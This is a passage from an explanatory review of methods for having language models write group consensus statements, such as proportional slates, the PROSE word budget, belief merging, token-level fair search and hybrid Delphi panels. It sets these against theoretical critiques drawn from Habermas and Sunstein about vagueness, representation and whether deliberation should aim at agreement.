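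The comparison used 50 trials, each with 40 people from a survey about chatbots. Statements written for a handful of like-minded people were the most reliable. Statements written for all 40 were mediocre more often than those written for five people chosen at random. The scores were predictions, because the participants never saw the statements. Still, the results are some of the most direct evidence that asking a model to please a large, mixed group makes its statements worse, and that grouping like-minded people first helps.

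Even within a group, though, the prompt for the abortion survey encourages vagueness. It tells the model to judge its paragraph by the least satisfied person and to omit anything on which people fundamentally disagree. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, which instead searches for one fair statement, describes this as maximising egalitarian welfare within a larger framework aimed at proportional representation. People sorted into groups have less to disagree about, but the text still tends to leave out whatever they dispute.

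A model also needs to take in the views of enough people at once. Fish and colleagues prove that with 100 people and five statements, no algorithm can guarantee balanced justified representation if the model writes for at most 16 people at a time. There could be a statement that all 100 people love, but for any 16 people the model might return one that appeals only to them. Five such statements would satisfy 80 people and leave 20 without a statement they like. The researchers consider this case contrived. If people's preferences have some structure, a random sample is enough, and it doesn't have to grow with the population.

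### The two pilots

The first pilot, in November 2023, was part of an OpenAI grant programme on democratic input to AI. One hundred US residents answered questions about how far chatbots should adapt to their users, and another 100 rated the resulting slate of statements. Each statement had to give one rule, a reason and an example.

Four of the five statements were about privacy and users' control over their data, and the other was about truthfulness. The repetition reflects what people wrote, since 72 of the first 100 had mentioned privacy or user control. The rule that users should always be able to choose whether a chatbot remembers their data was fairly specific. The rule to "prioritize user privacy and data security" was looser, and it was the only one the model had written for everyone who remained, 60 people at the time. Seven of the raters felt relatively poorly represented, and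 four of them doubted that companies would respect users' choices or keep their data safe, a problem that a rule without a means of enforcement does not address.

The second pilot, in August 2024, used the abortion survey. Another 100 people rated the slate alongside a baseline slate that GPT-4o wrote in one go from all the survey responses. They rated how well each statement captured their viewpoint, with instructions that an ideal summary should be "concrete and actionable". This wording should lower the ratings of platitudes, unlike the Habermas Machine's question, which asked only whether people agreed.

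The researchers then matched 20 raters to each statement to maximize overall fit. Of the 100 raters, 54 said their statement captured their view "exceptionally" and 30 said "excellently", the top two of seven levels. These ratings are high for such a divisive subject, but each person was matched to a statement after rating all of them, which would raise the ratings of almost any varied slate.

In a more informative comparison, Fish and colleagues checked the algorithm's slate and the baseline's slate against each other's statements. The largest group with a valid complaint had 5 people for the algorithm's slate and 9 for the baseline's. Counting everyone who preferred one of the other slate's statements to their own gave 6 and 12. The algorithm did better, but a violation takes 20 people, so the baseline passed as well. The test also covered only five alternatives to each slate, whereas the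 definition covers every statement anyone could write.

Three of the algorithm's five statements were nearly identical calls for legal abortion. About 60 of the first 100 participants had preferred examples with that message, so three of the five places was a proportional share. The slate was less precise about when abortion should be legal. The third statement would allow it only under "specific circumstances", which it left undefined. The statement from the fifth and last round would permit it when the mother's life is in danger, and in cases of rape or incest "within an early timeframe", but did not address other cases.

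The baseline's statements were more precise on this point, although they represented the group less well. One would ban abortion in all cases, another allowed exceptions only for rape, incest and danger to the mother's life, and a third proposed a limit after the first or second trimester. About 8 of the original participants had preferred an example with a first-trimester limit, too few for it to get a place on the algorithm's slate.

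### A budget of words

Three near-copies are a clumsy way to show that a view is common. Boehmer and colleagues instead give the whole slate a budget of words, so that a larger group can have a longer statement. If *n* people share a budget of *B* words, a statement of *c* words needs

*c* × *n* / *B*

supporters, rounded up. With 80 people and 160 words, for example, a 20-word statement needs 10 supporters.

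The PROSE system starts by looking for statements that people would like very much. The model drafts statements of various lengths, and PROSE adds one to the set if enough people are predicted to approve of it at the required level. It then sets those supporters aside and continues with everyone else. When no draft has enough support, it lowers the required level of approval and tries again.

PROSE has three defences against empty text. The prompt asks for "a single, clear stance", with a "VERY HIGH" level of detail and no list of viewpoints. The second defence is in the scoring. Boehmer and colleagues noticed that language models tend to give short, generic statements higher ratings, so they subtract a penalty for missing detail:

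score = agreement − (6 − specificity) / 5.

Agreement and specificity both run from 1 to 6, and specificity measures how many details of the person's own opinion appear in the statement. The penalty for missing details is at most one point, so a platitude with perfect agreement and no details scores 6 − 1 = 5, the same as a statement that includes every detail and has an agreement score of 5. Specificity is also closer to coverage than to precision, because a vague opinion has few details to include.

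The last defence is a minimum length of 10 words for drug reviews and 8 for suggestions about a city. PROSE drops the minimum at the lowest level of approval, so people not satisfied by any other statement may be represented by a fragment. One slate about a contraceptive pill ends with the single word "Disappointing." The minimum seems to apply to the length requested from the model rather than to the length of what it writes, since many of the city statements have only seven words.

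Boehmer and colleagues tested PROSE on three sets of 80 drug reviews and on comments by 41 residents of Bowling Green, the Kentucky town whose Polis discussion Claude had summarised. They had no human ratings. GPT-4o estimated how well each person's assigned statement captured their opinion, from 1 to 6:

| Method | Contraceptive, all ratings equally common | Contraceptive, mostly extreme ratings | Weight-loss drug | Bowling Green |
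|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE | **3.42** | **3.87** | **3.39** | **3.54** |
| Five statements of any length | 3.05 | 3.11 | 3.20 | 2.76 |
| One statement per cluster of similar people | 3.14 | 3.28 | 3.02 | 2.79 |
| One prompt with all the opinions | 2.76 | 3.10 | 2.75 | 3.06 |

PROSE had the highest score every time, even though the slates of five statements were two to three times as long. A 3 means a statement captures most of a person's opinion with some omissions or contradictions, and a 4 means it captures about two-thirds of the details with few contradictions. Boehmer and colleagues checked the scoring against real votes by 51 Polis users. For 84% of them, comments they had voted for scored higher on average than comments they had voted against.

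But the best-scoring slate was not the most specific. PROSE's slate for Bowling Green had 19 short statements, including "Bowling Green desperately needs better traffic solutions." The slate with one statement per cluster included a request for a traffic circle on Fairview Avenue at Kereiakes Park. That request is 22 words long, so under PROSE's rule it would need six supporters out of 41, and six people can much more easily agree on a general complaint about traffic. Some of PROSE's short statements were quite specific, such as a call for traffic cameras. Still, requiring more supporters for longer statements makes it harder for groups, especially small ones, to get details into the slate.

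The order of PROSE's steps adds to the problem. At a high level of approval, a long statement often falls just short of the support it needs. PROSE then picks a shorter statement that some of the same people support, and sets those people aside. By the time PROSE lowers the level, the long statement has lost too many supporters to qualify. Boehmer and colleagues say this happens repeatedly, which is why PROSE's slates contain several short statements with similar messages.

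### Guarantees from a fallible model

Boehmer and colleagues also calculated how much the guarantee weakens when the model makes mistakes. Suppose its predictions are off by at most *β* levels, and its statements are at most *δ* levels less popular than the best possible ones. Suppose also that its statements attract at least a fraction *γ* of the best statement's supporters, and that it in effect considers only statements up to a fraction *μ* of the permitted length. The guarantee then protects only groups at least 1/(*γμ*) times the usual size, and only if their assigned statements fall more than 2*β* + *δ* levels short.

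If *β* and *δ* are both 1, *γ* is 0.8 and *μ* is 0.9, a group that would normally need 20 people needs 28, and the permitted shortfall is three levels. On a scale from 1 to 6, everyone in the group could rate an alternative at 6 and their assigned statements at 3, and still have no valid complaint. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a smaller shortfall with a model this inaccurate.

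These are worst cases, and simulations went better. In 45 of 100 trials with 60 simulated people and errors of about this size, the most thorough version of the algorithm left some group with a valid complaint under the original, error-free condition, but the complaints were usually much milder than the guarantee allows. PROSE tries only some of the possible lengths to save money, so even the weaker guarantee does not strictly cover it. In the tests on real text, between 5% and 19% of a sample of alternative statements gave some group a valid complaint against PROSE's slate, according to GPT-4o's scores, compared with 13% to 68% for the other methods.

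Thorough methods also take a lot of time and computation. PROSE took 31 to 65 minutes per slate, and the model had to read up to 25 million tokens for no more than 80 people. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) accepts that methods of this kind can achieve representation, but not that they are scalable at the time of use. Newer models should be faster and more accurate, but better predictions cannot help if the model never writes the statement that a group would have preferred. In the wage example, the teachers might have loved a $15 minimum that began only after an independent review, but they could end up with A if the model doesn't write that statement.

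A slate also leaves the decision to somebody else. An official who received the wage slate would learn that most people want $30 at once and that a fifth want no rise. B, the compromise with the highest average rating, might not appear on the slate, because nobody likes it best. Chooi and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the original slate algorithm, have since worked on choosing one statement for the whole group. Boehmer and colleagues write that their work is at most meant to inform decisions, not automate them.

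Fish and colleagues recommend having participants rate the finished slate, as they did in both pilots. If 20 people out of 100 turn out to prefer the same alternative, the organisers can run the process again or choose a slate that passes on the actual ratings. The result then no longer depends on the model's predictions, but the check covers only the statements people have seen, and the abortion pilot had ten of these.

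## How can a single statement be kept specific?

A slate can't replace every group statement, because a ballot question, a law or a joint letter needs a single text. An organiser who wants that text to be specific can change how the model reads the opinions, how it writes the statement, or how someone settles the final wording. Critique rounds affect the wording by letting participants object that a draft is empty.

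The best-tested method is also the simplest. When Low and colleagues asked a model for specifics, both of their judges rated its statements about twice as high for actionability as those from a plain prompt. More elaborate methods try to keep detail that participants can also accept, but researchers have mostly tested them for other qualities:

| Method | Acts on | What researchers measured | Specificity |
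|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that asks for specifics | Writing | Actionability and representation | Large gain |
| Letting human drafters hear people's reasons | Writing | Quality of the draft and predicted support | No clear gain |
| Summarising by separate beliefs | Reading | How well summaries reflect disagreement | Not measured |
| Token-level search | Writing | Fit with the least satisfied participant | Not measured |
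| Hybrid Delphi | Wording | Agreement and types of reasoning | Not measured |

### Sorting the claims before writing

A summariser usually has to work out what a group thinks and put it into words at the same time. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* separates these steps. One model extracts the claims from each text, a formula combines them, and another model writes up the result. This method takes every text into account, whereas COOP leaves some out.

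The researchers tested this on 914 films from the review site Rotten Tomatoes, with an average of 94 critics' reviews per film. A large model, Qwen2.5-72B, recorded whether each review was positive or negative about seven aspects, such as plot, script and pacing. A verdict on a film is a list of seven ones and zeros. The formula, which comes from a branch of logic called belief merging, counts the aspects on which a list differs from each review, and picks the list with the smallest total.

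Suppose 60 critics like a film's pacing and 34 don't. A list that calls the pacing good differs from 34 reviews on that aspect, and one that calls it bad differs from 60. If the formula simply adds up these differences, the best list takes the majority's view on every aspect. Belief merging, which the researchers present as an alternative to majority voting, seems here to amount to seven majority votes, with an average wherever there is a tie.

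In the comparison closest to plain prompting, a model read all the raw reviews and followed one instruction to summarise them without omitting any significant aspect. GPT-4.1 scored the summaries out of 10 for coverage of the critics' opinions and for contrast, meaning how explicitly they showed disagreement:

| Model writing the summary | Coverage, raw reviews | Coverage, merged beliefs | Contrast, raw reviews | Contrast, merged beliefs |
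|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 1.45 | **6.89** | 1.18 | **6.42** |
| Llama, 8 billion | 3.84 | **7.21** | 3.25 | **6.79** |
| Qwen, 4 billion | **7.09** | 7.03 | **6.68** | 6.63 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | **7.17** | 7.13 | 6.36 | **6.71** |
| GPT-5 | **7.03** | 6.88 | **6.66** | 5.13 |

Only the two small Llama models gained much. The researchers print every summary for only one film, and for that film both models had responded to the raw reviews with programming instructions instead of a summary. In addition, a much larger model had already processed the reviews for them. GPT-5 became clearly worse at showing disagreement, which makes sense if the formula had already removed most of it.

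The printed summaries suggest that merging also removed detail. From the raw reviews of *The Words*, a drama about literary plagiarism, GPT-5 wrote about the plagiarism, the story-within-a-story and the actor Jeremy Irons. From the merged beliefs, it wrote that good performances and visuals could not make up for "thin plotting, clumsy writing, and dragging pacing". This second summary could describe hundreds of films, because GPT-5 saw only the seven verdicts when writing it.

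The fault lies more in which claims are chosen than in separating them. A system that recorded only whether people wanted a higher minimum wage would treat demands for $15 and $30 as the same. If it recorded the amount, the timetable and the help for small firms separately, the merged result could be as precise as what people wrote. It might also be incoherent, for instance if one majority wanted tax relief and another rejected every way of paying for it. Belief merging can prevent this by letting the organiser set rules that the result must satisfy, such as no relief without a source of funds.

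### Choosing each word for the least satisfied person

*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025; AAMAS conference, 2026) presents a method that intervenes while the model is writing. The method treats a statement as a series of choices. The state is the text so far, and each action either adds a token (a word or word fragment) or ends the text.

Each participant has a separate prompt containing only their own opinion. The probability *p*ᵢ that a model with participant *i*'s prompt gives to a token is taken as a sign of how well the token suits that person. The participant's score for a statement is the sum of the logarithms:

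*U*ᵢ = log *p*ᵢ(first token) + log *p*ᵢ(second token) + … + log *p*ᵢ(last token).

The system looks for the statement whose lowest score is highest. The researchers illustrate this with two people, one who wants solar power and one who wants nuclear power. The table multiplies the probabilities instead of adding their logarithms, which gives the same order:

| "We should…" | Solar supporter | Nuclear supporter | Lower score |
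|---|---|---|---|
| invest in clean energy with a diverse portfolio | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 | **0.56** |
| go nuclear | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| invest in clean energy prioritizing solar | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 0.14 |
| wait and see | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The "diverse portfolio" wins, although it leaves open which energy source should get the money. The example uses made-up numbers, but it shows that the egalitarian rule can favour vague wording even when the rule guides the choice of every word.

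The researchers use beam search because there are too many possible texts to check them all. A model that has read all the opinions suggests likely next tokens. The system scores each extended text by how satisfied the least satisfied participant is with it, keeps the best four, and repeats until the texts are complete. A second method, finite lookahead, examines short continuations before choosing each token.

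The researchers expect lookahead to reduce hedging. A system that considers only the next token may pick an uninformative one because nobody objects to it, whereas a longer phrase can start with something controversial and then qualify it. This is plausible, but in the main experiment the system looked only four tokens ahead, or about three words. A café owner who dislikes "$15 an hour" might accept it "with tax relief for firms with fewer than 20 employees", but the system would have to look much further ahead to find that qualification.

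### A fairness guarantee for a lottery

The paper also proves a fairness guarantee, but it doesn't apply to the texts that beam search or lookahead produces. It covers a random policy, which in effect draws one statement from a lottery over all the complete statements under consideration. A lottery is in the "ex-ante core" if no coalition could do better with its own share of the probability. A coalition of *m* people out of *n* can block lottery *L* if some other lottery *L*′ satisfies

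(*m*/*n*) × *E*ᵢ(*L*′) ≥ *E*ᵢ(*L*)

for every member *i*, and exceeds it for at least one. Here *E*ᵢ is the expected probability of the drawn statement under participant *i*'s prompt. The lottery that maximises the product of everybody's *E*ᵢ is always in the core.

Suppose three cleaners want a statement demanding $30 immediately, and two café owners want one demanding no rise. Each person scores their preferred statement 1 and the other 0. If the $30 statement has probability *q*, the product of the five expected scores is *q*³(1 − *q*)², which is highest when *q* is 3/5. The owners make up 40% of the group and already have a 40% chance of getting their statement, so they can't do better with their share. The lottery is fair before the draw ("ex ante"), but afterwards either the cleaners or the owners are left with a statement they reject.

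The guarantee doesn't protect against vagueness either. If "Everyone who works should be fairly paid" scored 0.9 with all five people, the lottery would pick it every time. The researchers confirmed the guarantee in a simulation with only 81 possible statements. They say they did not obtain a theoretical guarantee for a single statement.

### Results that depend on the marker

The main experiment used three questions from the Habermas Machine's data, including whether it is okay to use animals for food. The researchers measured each statement's perplexity under the prompt of the least satisfied participant. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 4 means that the geometric mean of the token probabilities is 1/4. Average perplexity was 2.87 for beam search, 4.18 for lookahead, 6.35 for the best of four ordinary drafts, 9.67 for a prompted imitation of the Habermas Machine, and 15.69 for the machine's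 original statements.

Beam search had a large advantage in this test, because the same small Llama model wrote its statements, guided the search and marked the results. The appendix to *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* describes a fairer comparison, in which Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion parameters, wrote the statements and two other models also marked them. GPT-4.1 ranked the statements from six methods on behalf of each participant, and the last column gives the average of each method's worst rank:

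| Method | Perplexity, marked by Gemma | Perplexity, marked by Llama | Worst rank out of 6, by GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 50 drafts | **7.43** | **7.58** | **3.33** |
| Best of 10 drafts | 9.03 | 7.67 | 4.33 |
| Beam search | 7.84 | 10.16 | 5.07 |
| Finite lookahead | 8.01 | 8.49 | 5.80 |
| Prompted Habermas Machine | 17.11 | 12.48 | 5.40 |

Writing 50 drafts and keeping the best one did better than either search method on all three measures. Widening the beam from four texts to eight made the results worse. On this evidence, an organiser has little reason to choose beam search over many ordinary drafts, even if the only goal is to satisfy the least satisfied participant.

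### Likely words and lost endings

A probability score could itself favour generic text, because a phrase like "we need to work together" is likely whatever a participant believes. Suppose a model gives "$15" a probability of 5% with no opinion in its prompt and 10% with a cleaner's opinion, while "fair" gets 50% either way. "Fair" still scores five times as high as "$15", even though the opinion only made "$15" more likely. Dividing each probability with the opinion by the probability without it would put "$15" ahead, with a score of 2 against 1 for "fair".

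The researchers made this kind of comparison in a separate test to check that the model responds to the right words. When they told it that a user favoured stricter gun laws, its scores changed most at the choice between "less" and "more" strict. The scores therefore carry information about opinions, but the search uses the raw probabilities, which are also higher for familiar phrasing. When the researchers compared similar scores with 42 people's ratings of statements about abortion, they found a correlation they call "somewhat low", although it rose as they gave the model more of each person's opinion.

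None of these tests measures specificity, and the evidence from the sample statements is mixed. For the residents of Bowling Green, beam search produced the statement with the best perplexity, 3.29, which covered affordable housing, public transport, mental-health resources and better roads. The imitation of the Habermas Machine produced the one with the worst, 14.08, but it mentioned traffic cameras, renters' rights and arts education. This is consistent with the score favouring generic text. On Britain's ties to Europe, however, the beam-search statement suggested membership of "the European Union or a similar entity", which is more definite than the call for "collaborative efforts" on trade and immigration in the best of the four ordinary drafts.

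The search methods end with a polishing step, which could also remove detail. The prompt for this step limits the model to fixing the end of the text by removing repetition and completing or deleting an unfinished sentence, and it forbids adding new information. Polishing is therefore unlikely to make the whole statement blander, but it could remove a qualification, since these often come last. If the search stopped at "Firms with fewer than 20 employees should", the model might delete the sentence, and with it the only mention of small firms. The paper doesn't compare statements before and after polishing, so it doesn't show whether such detail is lost.

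### "Yes, if"

People who draft a statement by hand can answer an objection with a condition or an exception. In the Agora study by Ravi and colleagues, one student responded to concerns about skilled workers by proposing to raise the minimum wage for everyone and set a higher minimum for first responders. But the students were trying to maximise predicted support, and such details didn't always increase it. Another student added a subsidy for small businesses and found that the model "acted like it never existed". A third concluded that "the less you say, it seems better."

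Hearing the interviewees' reasons made little difference to specificity, which averaged 1.68 out of 3 for students who could hear them and 1.57 for the others. Specificity differed much more between topics. On a scale from 0 to 100, students who heard the reasons averaged 68 on the minimum wage and 44 on whether companies should prefer domestic workers. They may have known more about wages, or they may have been tired by the time they did the hiring task, which everybody did second.

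A condition can make statement B, the rise to $15 over three years with tax relief for small firms, more specific. B doesn't say what should happen if the legislature passes the rise but delays the relief, which could be one reason why the café owner rated it only 3. A conditional version might read:

"Yes to $15 an hour over three years, but firms with fewer than 20 employees need to pay each increase only if the tax relief is in force."

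Suppose four people judge whether each version permits a law that makes small firms pay the increase before they get relief. Under B, two might say yes and two no, giving the maximum DELTA ambiguity score of 1. Under the conditional version, all four should say no, giving a score of 0. The conditional version is clearer, but not necessarily more popular. The café owner might raise her rating, while a cleaner at a small firm might lower his because he could wait longer for his pay rise.

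Conditions can also be vague, like some of the precise-sounding policies that Dong and colleagues wrote. "Yes, if small firms can afford it" could win over both a café owner who is sure they can't and a cleaner who is sure they can. A useful condition therefore has to specify who decides whether it has been met, and by what measure. People may still accept it because they predict opposite outcomes, but events will show who was right.

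If no condition satisfies everybody, the text can list what is agreed and what is disputed. For the wage group, it might record that everybody accepts tax relief for small firms, three people want $30 immediately, one prefers $15 over three years, and one wants a smaller rise. All five could endorse this as accurate. It is precise about the disagreement, but whoever sets the wage must still choose a figure.

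### Experts who have to explain their answers

The hybrid Delphi model of Speed and Metwally combines conditions with a record of what remains disputed. They tested it on training advice for recreational athletes. A specialist facilitator, with help from Gemini 2.5 Pro, drew up a questionnaire from published evidence. Six senior experts rated each item from 1 to 5 and had to justify every rating. Gemini answered the same questions as a separate respondent. The facilitator then sorted the items into four categories:

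- **Strong consensus:** at least 75% of the experts agree, for shared reasons.
- **Conditional consensus:** the ratings vary, but the reasons point to the same conditions.
- **Operational consensus:** 67% to 74% lean the same way, and the others have only minor reservations.
- **No consensus:** the ratings or reasons conflict.

In the study of strength and mixed training, the experts reached conditional consensus on 94 of 159 items, strong consensus on 60 and operational consensus on 5. A conventional Delphi study, which counts only ratings, might have recorded many of those 94 as failures to agree. In the study of endurance running, the experts reached some form of consensus on 132 of 143 items. The published principles describe some of the remaining disputes, including the lack of any agreed rule on how many rest days a runner needs.

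Gemini often attached general conditions to its answers, but it lacked the experts' practical judgement. In an earlier test on insomnia, it leaned the same way as a panel of sleep experts on 19 of 20 items. The exception concerned a class of sleeping drugs. The experts were cautious about them because long-term data were limited, while Gemini endorsed them without qualification. Gemini also gave no reasons based on experience, practicality or the stage a patient had reached.

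Experience also seems to have helped people be specific. In the strength study, more than half of the answers from less experienced trainers contained generic remarks such as "depends on the person". But Speed and Metwally also credit the senior experts with qualifiers such as "when appropriate" and "if fatigue permits", which are hardly more precise out of context. One facilitator classified all the reasons and decided when differing views were compatible, so some real disagreements could have been classified as conditional. Speed and Metwally both worked at Google, which makes Gemini and paid for the study.

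The study didn't compare the specificity of its results with that of an ordinary Delphi panel's. The running principles vary in specificity, from a recovery period of 48 to 72 hours between hard sessions, which a coach could put straight into a timetable, to "Training Must Fit Life". The study had only one round, so the experts rated the questionnaire's items but never voted on the finished principles.

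## Should deliberation aim at a statement everyone accepts?

Some political theorists would object to an AI mediator that aims for agreement even if its statements were precise. They think deliberation should help people examine their views and reasons, whether or not they end up agreeing. Most of this criticism concerns the Habermas Machine, named after the late German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, a leading theorist of deliberative democracy.

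### The case against aiming for agreement

In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández (2025) argues that deliberation doesn't fail when it ends without agreement, since people can test one another's arguments and discover that their positions are irreconcilable. In his view, the machine's published design rules out this outcome.

He is partly right, because the procedure always produces a winning statement and participants have no option to reject both the initial and the revised one. But participants don't necessarily agree with the winning statement. In most of the divided discussions that Bakker and colleagues ran with an earlier system, at least one person did not agree with the statement written by the system's best version. Participants can therefore withhold their approval, but the finished text has no place to record this.

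Palomo Hernández also objects that participants never answer one another, since they write and rank everything in private. If a café owner writes that a higher minimum wage would force her to cut staff, a cleaner can't ask her how many people she would lay off. A conference abstract from the Australian Political Studies Association compares such tools to "sophisticated surveys".

Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, makes a similar complaint in *Computation and Deliberation*, a post on the *Communications of the ACM* blog. He thinks friction between people is much of what makes deliberation useful, because disagreements and emotional responses reveal the values behind a position. He also notes that the experiments didn't measure whether participants came to trust or respect one another. Without such measures, he argues, it is hard to tell real engagement from a compromise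 in wording that leaves the underlying tensions unresolved.

Another objection, from Palomo Hernández, is that selecting drafts by predicted rankings treats preferences as if people formed them outside the process, whereas deliberation should give people room to reflect on what they ought to want.

Many groups moved to the same side of a question during the experiments, so participants' preferences weren't fixed. Palomo Hernández accepts that people changed their positions but attributes this to a text chosen for its predicted popularity, not to arguments between peers. The experiments can't show whether such arguments would have done better, because participants never discussed the questions directly with each other. His objection is therefore stronger as a claim about how people should change their minds than as a claim that the machine prevents them from doing so.

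Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, is more sympathetic. He accepts that AI can benefit deliberation, but raises concerns about the kind of agreement a "generator of consensus" produces, whom it includes and what idea of rationality it assumes. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, summarises Volpe's worry as one about autonomy, which people lose if they can't contest how a system represents them. The Habermas Machine's critique round gives participants some chance to do this, but they can't trace a clause back to the opinions behind it or veto a sentence that misstates their view.

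### What Habermas wrote about consensus

The machine's developers explain its name by saying that Habermas expected agreement to emerge when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. Palomo Hernández calls this a misunderstanding. He reads Habermas as saying that people who deliberate don't have to reach agreement but must be open to it, because otherwise they are only trying to impose their views. He cites a 2022 article in which Habermas describes consensus as "unattainable".

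Jezierska (2019), in *With Habermas against Habermas. Deliberation without Consensus*, shows that Habermas's texts are less one-sided. She also wants deliberation without consensus, but argues that this requires departing from him. She quotes his principle that laws are legitimate only if they "can meet with the assent of all citizens" through discussion. For Habermas, people can accept a compromise for different reasons, but a consensus must rest on "identical reasons able to convince the parties in the same way".

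His later work is more cautious. He writes that a definitive consensus would make all further communication unnecessary and therefore "cannot be presented as a meaningful goal". He also always left room in politics for bargaining, compromise and voting alongside the search for consensus.

Both the developers and their critics can find support in Habermas for their views on whether deliberation should aim at agreement. He is more clearly on the critics' side about discussion. In his account, people make claims, give reasons for them, and publicly accept or reject one another's claims. He also thought they should be willing to look at their own traditions "through the eyes of a stranger", which is hard to do without hearing from strangers.

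Apart from the isolation, the machine falls short of his standard because participants report how much they agree with a statement, but not why. Suppose a café owner and a cleaner both accept a $15 minimum wage over three years. The owner expects her customers to have more money to spend, and the cleaner thinks his work deserves higher pay. Habermas would call this a compromise, however strongly they both endorsed it, because their reasons differ.

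Jezierska also discusses Habermas's argument that as societies become more diverse, their shared norms become more general and abstract, because the norms have to withstand a wider range of criticism. She replies, following the literary and legal theorist Stanley Fish, that people will then fight over what those norms mean. For example, everyone in a large, varied group might accept "fair pay" and be no closer to choosing between $15 and $30.

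She proposes instead that deliberation aim at understanding, followed by a vote if the group needs a decision. This removes one reason for vague wording, since people can vote on a precise proposal even if some of them don't accept it. Some people will still be outvoted, but nobody has to describe them as part of a consensus.

### Common ground that includes the dispute

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* replies to some of these criticisms. Tessler and colleagues cite Sætra, but they first presented the paper in April 2025, six months before Palomo Hernández's article appeared, so it isn't a direct reply to him. They say that the machine's goal is "common ground", a term they take from linguistics for whatever people accept for the purposes of a conversation, even if they don't hold it as a deep personal belief.

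Common ground can take several forms. A statement might express shared values ("We believe ABC"), or it might set out a disagreement ("The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y") to provide an agenda for the next discussion. Participants might also reach a "meta-consensus", in which they accept an outcome as legitimate because the process was fair, even though some dislike it.

In principle, the broader definition answers the objection that deliberation needn't end in agreement, because a list of what the wage group accepts and what it disputes would count as a successful result.

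This answer is weaker for the system the researchers tested. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that its statements were of the "We believe" kind. The researchers also asked participants whether they personally agreed with each statement, which suits a shared belief better than an account of a dispute. A café owner who reads "Most of us want $30 immediately, but some oppose it" might agree because the sentence is accurate, or disagree because she opposes the $30. A developer who wanted statements that describe disagreement would probably have to ask participants a different question, such as whether the text describes the group correctly, and train the reward model on their answers.

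Switching between the two meanings of acceptance can also misrepresent what people believe. The café owner might accept, for the sake of discussion, that the minimum wage will rise, so that she can argue about tax relief. If the group statement then begins "We believe the minimum wage should rise", it presents her working assumption as a belief she doesn't hold.

The broader definition doesn't address the lack of direct contact. Tessler and colleagues call the procedure "caucus mediation", in which people communicate only through the mediator. They argue that this makes participants more open about their true views, because nobody is there to judge them. They concede that it may also sacrifice trust, empathy and reciprocity, which people might need to carry out a policy they had supported in principle. In surveys after the experiments, participants often said they had learned about other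 viewpoints, and almost never reported feeling unwanted pressure. This partly answers Sætra, but people can learn about a view without respecting the person who holds it.

Palomo Hernández also objects that the machine presents its final statement as the end of the debate. Tessler and colleagues say that the outputs are proposals, which people can still criticise or reject. Whether the outputs are treated as proposals in practice depends more on the council or ministry that receives them than on the software.

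Other researchers would include disagreement in the statement. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, compare summaries of a group's views to compasses, which orient people without prescribing a route. They suggest a summary could set out both the minimum people agree on and the tensions they can't reconcile. Zaghouani proposes that every draft include a "tension" line naming unresolved conflicts of values, and link each clause to the contributions behind it. Zaghouani leaves this design for others to test, so it isn't yet clear whether participants would find such statements accurate or useful.

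### Agreeing on a case but not on the reasons

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has defended a more limited kind of agreement than Habermas's consensus. In a 1995 article, he described "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people settle a question without agreeing on the theory behind the answer. For example, people can support the same law protecting endangered species even if some believe in duties to nature, others want stable ecosystems, and others think an obscure species might one day yield a medicine.

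Sunstein saw this as a strength. People who lose an argument about a particular case can accept the result without giving up their deepest beliefs, because nobody has declared those beliefs wrong. Judges with very different philosophies can decide a case together for the same reason.

The café owner and the cleaner have an agreement of this kind if they both accept $15 over three years. It contrasts with "Everyone who works should be fairly paid", where they share a principle but can't use it to settle what anyone should earn:

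| | $15 an hour over three years | "Everyone who works should be fairly paid" |
|---|---|---|
| What they share | A policy | A principle |
| What they leave open | Why the policy is right | What the principle requires |
| Does it rule out a wage freeze? | Yes | They disagree |
| What happens next | An employer can plan for the rise | The dispute over the amount continues |

Sunstein's defence therefore supports group statements that leave out reasons, but it gives much less support to statements that leave out the policy. Dong and colleagues' DELTA test could distinguish the two, because it measures whether people apply a text to concrete cases in the same way, not whether they like it for the same reasons.

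This creates a problem for systems that reward explanation. Bakker and colleagues told participants that a high-quality statement justifies its position, and the Agora rubric gives points for a complete reason. Reasons can help a reader, but each one gives participants something else to reject. A mediator that wrote that the wage should rise "because employers keep too much of the profit" might lose the support of the café owner, who had accepted the figure. It might be better to state the policy once and then list the different reasons people gave for it, without attributing any of them to the whole group.

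Leaving out shared reasons causes a problem when circumstances change. Suppose a recession begins in the second year of the rise. The cleaner's reason for supporting it still applies, but the owner's may not, because her customers now have less to spend. The agreement sets the wage but gives them no common basis for deciding whether to delay the next increase. Habermas's stricter consensus would be more useful here, if they could reach it.

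### When ambiguity helps and when it misleads

Sunstein did not dismiss agreement on abstractions. He noted that people who disagree about hate speech can still write a guarantee of free speech into a constitution and leave others to work out how it applies. This ambiguity is useful because it lets people establish an institution they might never have created if they had to settle every case first.

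This arrangement is tolerable because the people who sign the text know that it leaves questions open, and because courts exist to answer them. Both conditions may be missing when a group agrees on a vague statement. The cleaner and the café owner may not realise that they read "fairly paid" differently, and the official who sets the wage then decides what it means without having taken part in the discussion.

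An openly ambiguous statement could avoid this. The group might write: "We agree that pay should be fair, but not on what a fair minimum would be. An independent commission should propose a figure by June." This leaves the wage vague but specifies who will resolve the question and when. The official can also see that the agreement on fairness is not support for any particular amount.

Ambiguity does more harm when it makes a minority appear to consent. Suppose all five members of a wage group endorse a platitude, and a minister cites their unanimous support when raising the minimum wage to $30. A café owner in the group endorsed the words but not the policy, so the minister could report the vote accurately and still misrepresent her.

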